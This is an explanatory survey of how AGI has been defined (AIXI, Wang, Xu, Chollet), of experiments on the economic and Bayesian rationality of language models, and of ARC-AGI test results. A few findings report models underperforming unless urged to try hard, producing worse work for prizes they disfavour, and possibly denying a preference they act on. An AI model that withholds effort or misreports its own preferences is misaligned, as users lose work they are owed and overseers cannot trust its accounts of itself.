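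Such an AIXI can fail at very easy tasks. If the rule is to predict a string of zeros and ones by a method that gets only every third digit right, AIXI will stick to it and earn a third of the possible reward, whereas random guessing would earn half. An AIXI built on a bad machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a good one. Any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

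Some machines look more natural than others, so one could try to exclude the ones Leike and Hutter built as unnatural. But they report that an attempt to identify the most natural machine mathematically failed. Requiring a short translator to and from some trusted machine doesn't help much, because somebody still has to choose the trusted machine. This requirement might not even exclude the rigged machines. If AIXI abandons the rule only when the expected reward for following it is less than a thousandth of the maximum, ten extra bits are enough to run a normal machine's programs on the rigged one.

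Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The formula still gives a definite ranking of agents once someone has chosen the reference machine, and a ranking that held on many different machines would be fairly convincing. Legg and Hutter did find that the ranking of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But Leike and Hutter's conclusion undermines Legg and Hutter's claim that universal intelligence depends on no subjective criteria, and it carries some authority because Hutter invented AIXI.

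### Versions that a computer can run

A more obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test serve different purposes, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. They can't check a sequence for every possible regularity, so they check for many and accept that they may miss some. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed. Similarly, one can keep the ideal definition of intelligence and estimate the score from a sample of environments.

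Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype test of universal intelligence and used it to compare several artificial agents. A tester generates programs at random, runs each as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards. The estimate depends on the choice of programming language, just as the universal intelligence measure depends on the choice of reference machine.

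Another practical difficulty is that a tester doesn't know in advance whether the subject is a fast program, a slow one or an animal, and so doesn't know how hard or long the test should be. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) addresses this with an anytime test, which starts with very simple environments and short sessions. It moves to harder ones when the agent succeeds and easier ones when it fails. The tester can stop at any point and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test has run. To make complexity computable, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced K with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that would run forever no longer counts as simple.

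Researchers have also devised computable versions of AIXI. One, called AIXItl, considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. It is still far too slow to use, since there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Veness and others built MC-AIXI, which restricts itself to one family of predictive models and samples possible futures instead of calculating them all. It learned small games such as noughts and crosses, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. MC-AIXI is fast enough to run because it gives up most of the environments that made AIXI universal. Computable versions are also vulnerable to bad reference machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes initial beliefs that stop AIXItl from taking any action.

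In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible" because no system with finite resources could have strong ability in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method works best on every problem. This objection seems to misread the formula. The theorem is usually taken to mean that no method is better than another on average, but that assumes all problems are equally likely, and Legg and Hutter deliberately gave them unequal weights. A system can also have a higher or lower score without being strong in every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that nobody has a clear way to assess progress by this measure is stronger, since Legg and Hutter themselves admitted that turning it into a test would be a large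 project.

### Wang's definition

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. He arrived at this definition by asking how a mind differs from an ordinary computer program. A program that sorts a list follows a procedure its author knew to be correct, and it finishes in time if the list is short. People constantly face problems they have no reliable method for solving, or only a method that would take too long. Wang thinks intelligence is for coping with such problems.

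He divides the shortage into three conditions. The system is finite, so its speed and memory are roughly constant and it must manage them. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. It is also open, which means nobody restricts in advance what it may be told or asked to do. A doctor in an emergency department works under all three conditions. Patients arrive while she is treating others, some have illnesses she has never seen, and she can't order every test for everyone.

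"Insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited memory, but enough for the sums it accepts. Wang uses this distinction to separate his view from the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people make reasonable choices with limited information and time. A system could trivially satisfy Simon's conditions by accepting only the tasks it can already solve, whereas an open system also has to respond reasonably to tasks it can't yet solve.

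Under these conditions, no answer is guaranteed to be correct or the best possible. Wang therefore considers a system rational if it does the best that its available knowledge and resources allow. He considers it adaptive if it uses its past experience to predict the future and to decide where to spend its effort, even if the future turns out to be completely different and its adjustments make things worse.

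Wang has spent decades developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program based on these principles. It works on many tasks at once and gives more time to those it has learned are important. Each of its beliefs has a value showing how far past evidence supports it. If the same question comes up twice, NARS may answer differently because it has learned something in between or is drawing on different beliefs. Wang doesn't use ordinary probabilities, partly because a system short of time can't guarantee that all its beliefs are consistent and can only repair the contradictions it finds. A system could therefore be intelligent by Wang's standard while breaking the rules of consistent belief that AIXI follows perfectly.

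One difficulty is that a system could try its best to adapt and still be useless. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people speak of intelligent animals and human experts. An attempt is also hard to test for. An examiner can count rewards without knowing anything about the agent, but to judge whether the agent did its best, the examiner must know what it had experienced and what resources it had.

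*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) accepts most of Wang's account and proposes a way to test for openness. In ordinary tests, developers who have seen a problem can build their own solution into the system. The paper therefore recommends testing systems in an artificial world that works differently from the real one and that developers can't examine until after the test. Neither the system nor its developers could then prepare for the particular problems. The proposal is a conceptual design and doesn't include scores for any system.

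### Xu's restatement

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, tried to reduce Wang's definition to something most researchers could accept. He starts from the axioms that an intelligent system can learn and that it has limited computing resources. He then defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment using limited resources, and general intelligence as the ability to do so in an open environment, where problems have no boundaries set in advance and old regularities may stop holding. Limited resources become insufficient in such an environment, so Xu regards this definition of general intelligence as almost equivalent to Wang's.

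The change of wording matters for narrow systems, such as a neural network that learns to recognise faces. Its resources are limited but may be enough for its job, so Xu can call it intelligent, though not generally intelligent, while Wang's stricter condition would exclude it. Xu also requires that, when the environment is fairly stable, an adapting system's performance tends to improve by some external measure and its internal state changes in some direction. This rules out a system that tries to adapt but achieves nothing, at least in surroundings where improvement is possible.

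Xu leaves room for further "principles" of intelligence without saying what they are. Neuroscientists might add rules about how connections between neurons change, and cognitive scientists might add perception, planning or emotion. This openness makes the definition easy to agree with, but two people who accept it could still disagree about whether a particular machine qualifies.

### Results, principles and resources

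Legg and Hutter considered resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. If limits are unavoidable, the definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent just because they had plenty of power. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human merely because its brain was smaller.

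Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or not. He adds that people don't usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by examining every possibility and picking the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

Wang thinks that intelligence includes deciding what to think about, what to forget and when to stop, none of which an agent with unlimited resources would have to do. He does not propose dividing ability by brain size, which the rat is a good argument against. The claim that limits are superfluous is also doubtful, because in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment waits for the agent to act. A machine that took a century over each move would score the same as one that made the same moves in a second, although only the faster one could treat a patient or drive a car. Their measure does account for how many rounds an agent needs to learn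 something, a kind of efficiency that Chollet later made central to his own definition.

Wang also objects, less convincingly, that in AIXI's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. The framework does allow actions to have lasting effects. In the slide game, climbing changes where the agent is and what will happen next. Only the rules stay fixed, and the agent doesn't know them at the start. Wang may still be right that no single program describes the world as an agent needs to understand it.

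Legg and Hutter are closer to Wang on results and principles than they first appear. The story of the $10 notes shows that they also prefer a sensible choice to a lucky one. They capture this by averaging results over all environments, so that luck cancels out. But an average needs weights, and Leike and Hutter showed that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. Wang avoids this problem because he assigns no probabilities to possible futures and judges an agent only against its own past, but this leaves him without a single number for comparing two agents.

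### A model that performs well but does not learn in use

The definitions differ on systems whose abilities are good but fixed. Deep Blue rates poorly under both, but for different reasons. Legg and Hutter observe that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Under their definition, it scores low because it fails in nearly every environment. Wang would deny it intelligence even at chess, since for him the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability". He compares such abilities to instinct in animals. They can work better than intelligence when the surroundings never change, but they do not adapt.

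A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that takes the whole history of its interaction and produces the next action. The rule never has to change, and even AIXI's doesn't. Learning consists of acting differently after different histories. A frozen model with the record of the coin game in its text could notice that the coins were biased, change its guess, and earn the full reward. If it ignored the record, it would lose reward in this game and in every other environment whose rules it had to discover. So a model must behave like a learner during the interaction to get a high score, but its weights don't have to change.

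Leike and Hutter proved that a computable agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's choices in a stored table covering every possible history up to some length. An agent with a table of any useful length would count as highly intelligent by the formula, but the table, like Block's machine with stored conversations, would be far too large to build. Unlike Block, Legg and Hutter do not care what happens inside an agent if it performs well in a wide range of environments.

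Xu takes nearly the opposite view of fixed models, writing that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but none in the test stage, when they only apply what they have learned. On this view, a frozen model that writes excellent programs is the product of an intelligent process but is no longer intelligent itself. Greater ability would not make it intelligent, because Xu regards problem-solving skills as something a system acquires through intelligence.

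In-context learning complicates this conclusion. The text that the model works from changes during a conversation, which may improve its answers. That seems to satisfy Xu's two conditions for adaptation, but only until the conversation ends. By Wang's standard, the model would adapt within each conversation but have a constant ability over any longer period.

A harness that keeps notes would extend the period, but the model can read only so much text at once, so some notes would eventually have to be discarded. If the model uses its experience to choose which ones, it is managing scarce resources in the way Wang has in mind. If the harness follows a fixed rule, such as deleting the oldest notes, its programmers have made the choice in advance.

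## How rationally language models infer and choose

AIXI follows the rules of rational belief and choice perfectly, but nobody can build it. Researchers can, however, test how closely language models follow the same rules by offering them choices and showing them evidence. Most of the tests come from economics and psychology, where experimenters had already used them on people and, for budget choices, on monkeys, rats and pigeons.

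### The principles

Preferences are transitive if they contain no cycles. Suppose an agent has a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with C again and $3 less. The trader can repeat this process, called a money pump, until the agent's money runs out. A person would probably notice by the second round. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the worry with AI agents is that they would be losing the money of somebody else who may not be watching.

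Expected utility theory extends consistency to gambles by requiring that a gamble be worth the average of what its outcomes are worth to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 how easily people break this rule. One choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Another is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options. Removing it lowers both averages by the same amount, whatever value someone puts on the two sums, so anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 11 per cent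 chance of $1 million.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later built prospect theory around such departures. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Describing the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain can therefore change what people choose.

Bayesian updating uses Bayes' rule to revise beliefs in light of new evidence. For example, a bag might contain either 70 red balls and 30 blue ones or 30 red and 70 blue, with both equally likely. Someone draws a red ball. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each bag by the chance of drawing red from it, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the mostly red bag and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the other. Dividing 0.35 by the total of 0.50 gives the mostly red bag a probability of 70 per cent. If the person puts the ball back and draws red again, the same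 calculation gives 84 per cent. Someone who said 75 per cent after the second draw would have updated too little. People often do this, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the habit as conservatism.

### Budget choices

Economists can also test consistency without asking people what they prefer. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend each day. On Monday meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Tuesday's basket would have cost her only 80 points on Monday, so she seems to prefer Monday's. But Monday's basket would also have cost her only 80 points on Tuesday, so she seems to prefer Tuesday's. If she always wants more of both goods, no fixed preferences can explain both purchases.

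Her choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which prohibits such contradictions in chains of any length. They also make her a money pump, because a trader could buy each basket on the day it costs 80 points and sell it to her for 100 on the day she wants it. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) explains how to turn such losses into a measure of irrationality. A more common score, from 0 to 1, reflects how much of the budget one has to disregard before the contradictions disappear. The shopper scores 0.80, which means disregarding 20% of her budget.

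In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (*PNAS*, 2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave this test to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. Depending on the version of the test, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and also recruited 347 people. The test is hard to pass by luck, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

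| Average consistency score | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than the human participants in all four domains when the prices took the form "1 point = X units". Its consistency fell sharply when the researchers wrote the prices as "Y points = 1 unit", although the budgets were the same. It also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 baskets. Both changes reduced people's consistency too, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 relied on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the format was unfamiliar.

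So the nearly perfect scores depended on one way of stating the problem, and they don't show that the choices were sensible. Somebody who always spends half their points on each good will never violate GARP, even if they dislike one of the goods. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) adds that two goods and a few budgets make a fairly easy test, and cites a 2025 experiment in which telling a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, made it substantially less consistent.

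A single score can't show which parts of rational choice a model handles poorly. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides economic rationality into many small elements, tests 14 models on them, and gives each model a "report card" whose weights the user can set.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models have consistent preferences about the world in general. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it, and checked how well these utilities predicted other choices.

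In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options formed cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values, as expected utility theory requires. These consistent preferences were not necessarily good ones. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly.

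Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picks the first option therefore looks indifferent between the options instead of inconsistent. Combining the answers makes sense for finding an underlying ranking, but a user normally asks only once, with the options in one order.

The choices were also hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, start work on whatever they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycling. But some of the weaker models strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for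 questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, where it could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from the order of the options or from conflicting values. That is right for judging the model's choices, but the cause matters for explaining the trend, because capable models may have become less sensitive to the order without having better-organised values. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

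Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter test to seven models with publicly available weights. If a model follows a single ranking with random noise, and it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All seven models deviated from this pattern by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question were held fixed. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

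This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' result, because choices can break the stricter rule without forming a cycle, and a few violations can still be too many to attribute to chance. Chawla and colleagues also tested smaller models. They suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent by itself, and that different answers reflect different rankings. Human answers to the car dilemmas fitted a mixture of about 2.6 rankings, and the answers of four models fitted mixtures of between 1.9 and 2.9. But the human answers came from many people, who presumably disagreed with one another, so on this measure a single model looks more like a crowd than a person. The models were also inconsistent about which of two cities is larger, which a conflict of values can't explain.

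Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, replying with a single letter and without reasoning first. The models never preferred an investment that was worse in both respects. After a correction for position bias, 11 of the 12 scored above 0.95 out of 1 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a clearly inferior third option should not affect the choice between the first two. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for a small Llama model. The extra option usually changed how strongly a model favoured one investment, which affects the choice only when the two are nearly equal.

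Models seem to be worse at numerical judgments than at choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, like those an agent needs to estimate what its user would pay. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An agent shopping for a user could therefore rank two hotels correctly and still overpay for the better one.

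### Gambles

Models seem to choose more rationally when they reason before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on four axioms that together imply expected utility. Models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning first, satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once.

Some of the questions were very easy. In one, the model had to maximise its money by choosing between a 67 per cent chance of $30 and a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Comparing 30 with 20 is enough to answer it. Allais's choices are hard for people because a guaranteed million is tempting, and this question has no such temptation.

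Tak and colleagues then looked more closely at Qwen3-4B, a small thinking model. It gambled almost exactly when the expected payout exceeded the sure amount, and it showed little sign of the human tendency to give losses extra weight. By the standard of maximising expected money, it was more rational than people usually are. Yet it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people do, and an instruction to act mildly afraid stopped it from gambling at all.

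Other experiments found less orderly behaviour. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared several models with people on a betting task. All the models distorted probabilities more than the people did, treating likely events as even more likely and unlikely ones as even less so. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found patterns like those described by prospect theory, and these patterns varied with the story around the gamble. It suggests that models picked up human habits of judgment along with human language. These two studies are older than the one by Tak and colleagues, and some of the disagreement could come from whether the models reasoned before answering, but it's hard to be sure because the tasks also differed.

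### Learning from evidence

Theory gives a reason to expect some Bayesian behaviour from language models. A model trained to predict text from many kinds of source predicts best if it infers which kind it is reading, using each new word as evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews a 2022 proof that an ideal predictor would learn from examples in its prompt in this way if its training data met certain conditions. The proof doesn't cover ordinary prompts in natural language, so researchers need experiments to find out what real models do.

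*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models in a simulated trial in which evidence arrived over three rounds. Large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating without being told to, and smaller ones were more erratic. All of them deviated from it in predictable ways, even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' rule.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model estimated how likely a hypothesis was before seeing the evidence, how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis, and how likely the hypothesis was afterwards. Their final estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from the earlier ones, as people's were in a 2019 experiment. But in over 95 per cent of cases the models treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule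 then gives certainty whatever the starting belief, so the update is easy to get right. A model that treats weak evidence as proof can pass this test and still be badly wrong. When the models judged a person who reasoned in the Bayesian way, Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness every time.

Training can improve how models update their guesses on new evidence. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate the answers of a program that applies Bayes' rule. These answers are better teaching material than the correct ones, which nobody has enough evidence to know early in a task. The program gives the best guess available at each stage, so its answers show how far each piece of evidence should move a guess. The title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their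 Beliefs Allow* (2026) points to a limit of the method. A model could learn to combine probabilities perfectly and still start from bad ones, as it would if it thought the mostly red bag contained only red balls.

### Knowing a rule and following it

The criterion of rational principles is about how a system forms beliefs and chooses actions, so being able to state a principle is neither sufficient nor necessary to meet it. Almost any current chatbot can explain why preferences should be transitive or work through the example of the bag, but this is not enough to meet the criterion. A pigeon with consistent preferences about grain meets the requirement of transitivity without being able to state it.

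Language models can act in ways that don't fit their own reasoning or the facts they've been given. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning Qwen3-4B gave when it had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote at length that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30, which was a better choice than its reasoning supported. The opposite happened in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), where Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins, although it had plenty left and the experimenters had told it its balance.

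*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models act on their own preferences. Seven models first chose between outcomes, and rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In one version of the prompt, the prize was an outcome the model ranked high, such as saving certain lives, and in the other it was one the model ranked low. Language models that judged the work without knowing the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

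The models don't always do their best, since judges preferred the work 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged the model to try hard. They also don't consistently do equally good work whatever they think of the prize, though that may be a fine policy for an assistant. Quality fell when the prize was something most models have learned to regard as harmful. The simplest reading is that the rankings describe how models answer questions about preferences and are weak evidence of what drives their work.

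### Verdict for each principle

No person follows these principles perfectly, so a definition of AGI that required this would exclude every human. A fairer standard is that a system follows them at least as well as people do, however the questions are asked.

The best models of 2026 mostly have transitive preferences. They show few cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, especially when researchers correct for the order of the options. Without a human comparison, it is unclear whether the models do better than people.

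Language models' choices partly conform to expected utility theory. Thinking models handle gambles with stated odds well, perhaps better than people do, but irrelevant options and changes of mood in the prompt can still sway what models choose.

Whether current models' choices reveal consistent preferences is unsettled. GPT-3.5's choices were more consistent than people's in one format, but its consistency fell much more than theirs did in two others. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a fair test of its successors would also have to vary the format.

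Large models usually update their beliefs in the direction Bayes' rule requires, and by roughly the right amount, but they make systematic errors that persist even when they are told to follow the rule.

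## Acquiring untaught skills in Chollet's ARC-AGI tests

GPT-3.5 divided its budget very consistently until researchers wrote the prices in an unfamiliar way. A high score may only show that a system has had plenty of practice at something similar. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill by building in what they know about the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess, or by supplying so much training data that the system rarely meets anything new. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system that learns badly can still perform very well.

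Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, phrases this as a question: "how quickly can you learn new skills?" On this view, a person who learns a board game in an evening may be more intelligent than a program that beats her at it after a million practice games.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

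Without some details, such as the weights for different tasks, Chollet's formula is:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the information a system has about a task before it starts. Experience is the information it gains from practice that is both relevant to the task and new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution practice does not provide.

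Chollet expressed all three as shares of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the system starts with 200 of those bits, its priors are 0.2. If the shortest program that handles the practice examples supplies 400 of the 1,000 bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. If it supplies all 1,000, the difficulty is 0, and the task adds nothing to the score however well the system does it.

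Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first started with priors of 0.2 and gained 0.2 from experience, so it scores 0.54 ÷ 0.4 = 1.35. The second started with priors of 0.5 and gained 0.4 from experience, so it scores 0.54 ÷ 0.9 = 0.6. The first scores higher because it had to work out more for itself.

Legg and Hutter's formula has no such divisor, so an agent that starts with a large store of knowledge gets full credit for whatever that knowledge helps it achieve. Both formulas depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate either score exactly.

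Chollet instead designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that roughly controls for most of the terms. Its tasks require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, each task is different, and each includes very few examples. If these controls work, a system's skill at the tasks is a fair guide to its efficiency.

### The grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 task usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, with each grid no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples of rules such as completing a pattern, making objects fall as if by gravity, or removing everything except the largest structure. The test-taker then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

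The puzzles assume what *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) calls innate human priors, such as counting, symmetry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Solving them requires no language or facts about the world. Two people who took the private version of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but the solver may have to apply several rules in order, or realise that some shapes are symbols that show what to do with others. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier ones. Each task was solved by at least two members of the public.

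In 2020, the best entry in the first public competition solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on a task's examples before answering. Thinking models then raised scores much further. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, tested in November 2026.

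ARC Prize believes that some of this progress comes from practice on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover nearly every kind of puzzle in the private test.

The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. This shows that the model had learned the format, but not how much it had been trained on the puzzles.

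A small model built by the technology company Cognizant is a clearer example of skill that comes from priors and experience. Its developers supplied the priors by designing it around the layout of the grids, and the experience by training it from scratch on ARC data. The model has 75 million weights and solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks after roughly four hours of training and testing on one chip. A single model of this kind solved about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's formula discounts skill gained this way, so the model would rate much lower on it than its score suggests.

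### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The launch prompt included the instructions "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It did not explain what the keys did or what counted as winning.

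In a game labelled cd82, the player has to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner by lining up a container and dipping it. One key rotates the container and another pours paint. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out what the first key did by its fourth step and what the second did by its sixth, but never combined the two discoveries to reproduce the picture.

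In another game, GPT-5.5 pursued the wrong goal because it mistook the game for Breakout, an old video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. These examples come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which studied 160 recorded attempts. On the private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has already learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

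ARC Prize published 25 of the games as demonstrations. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The 110 private games are harder than the public ones and mostly follow different rules, so practising on the public games should give a system limited help.

### Scoring by squared efficiency

A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it used compared with people. The tester divides the human action count by the system's count and squares the result. If the human count is 10 and the system needs 20 actions, it scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25 per cent. With 50 actions it would score 4 per cent, and ARC Prize normally stops an attempt at about that point to save money. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time before each one.

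Squaring gives slow trial and error almost no credit. It can also make a moderate difference in efficiency look like a large difference in ability. A system that finished every level with 1.8 times as many actions as humans would score only about 31 per cent.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15, so a system that fails only the last level can score at most 66.7 per cent. A system that uses fewer actions than the human baseline can earn slightly more than 100 per cent on a level, which can make up for a weaker level in the same game, but the total for a game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

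At launch in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, the foundation replaced this with the median player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an early, uninformed choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach. One lucky person could therefore set a baseline that a good player had no fair chance of matching.

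ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* still uses the median as its baseline, specifically the "upper median", so if four people complete a level, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions. The foundation's September analysis of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, also compared it with the median. This median excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so on a hard level the baseline reflects the performance of a fairly good player.

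### Scores from March to November 2026

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
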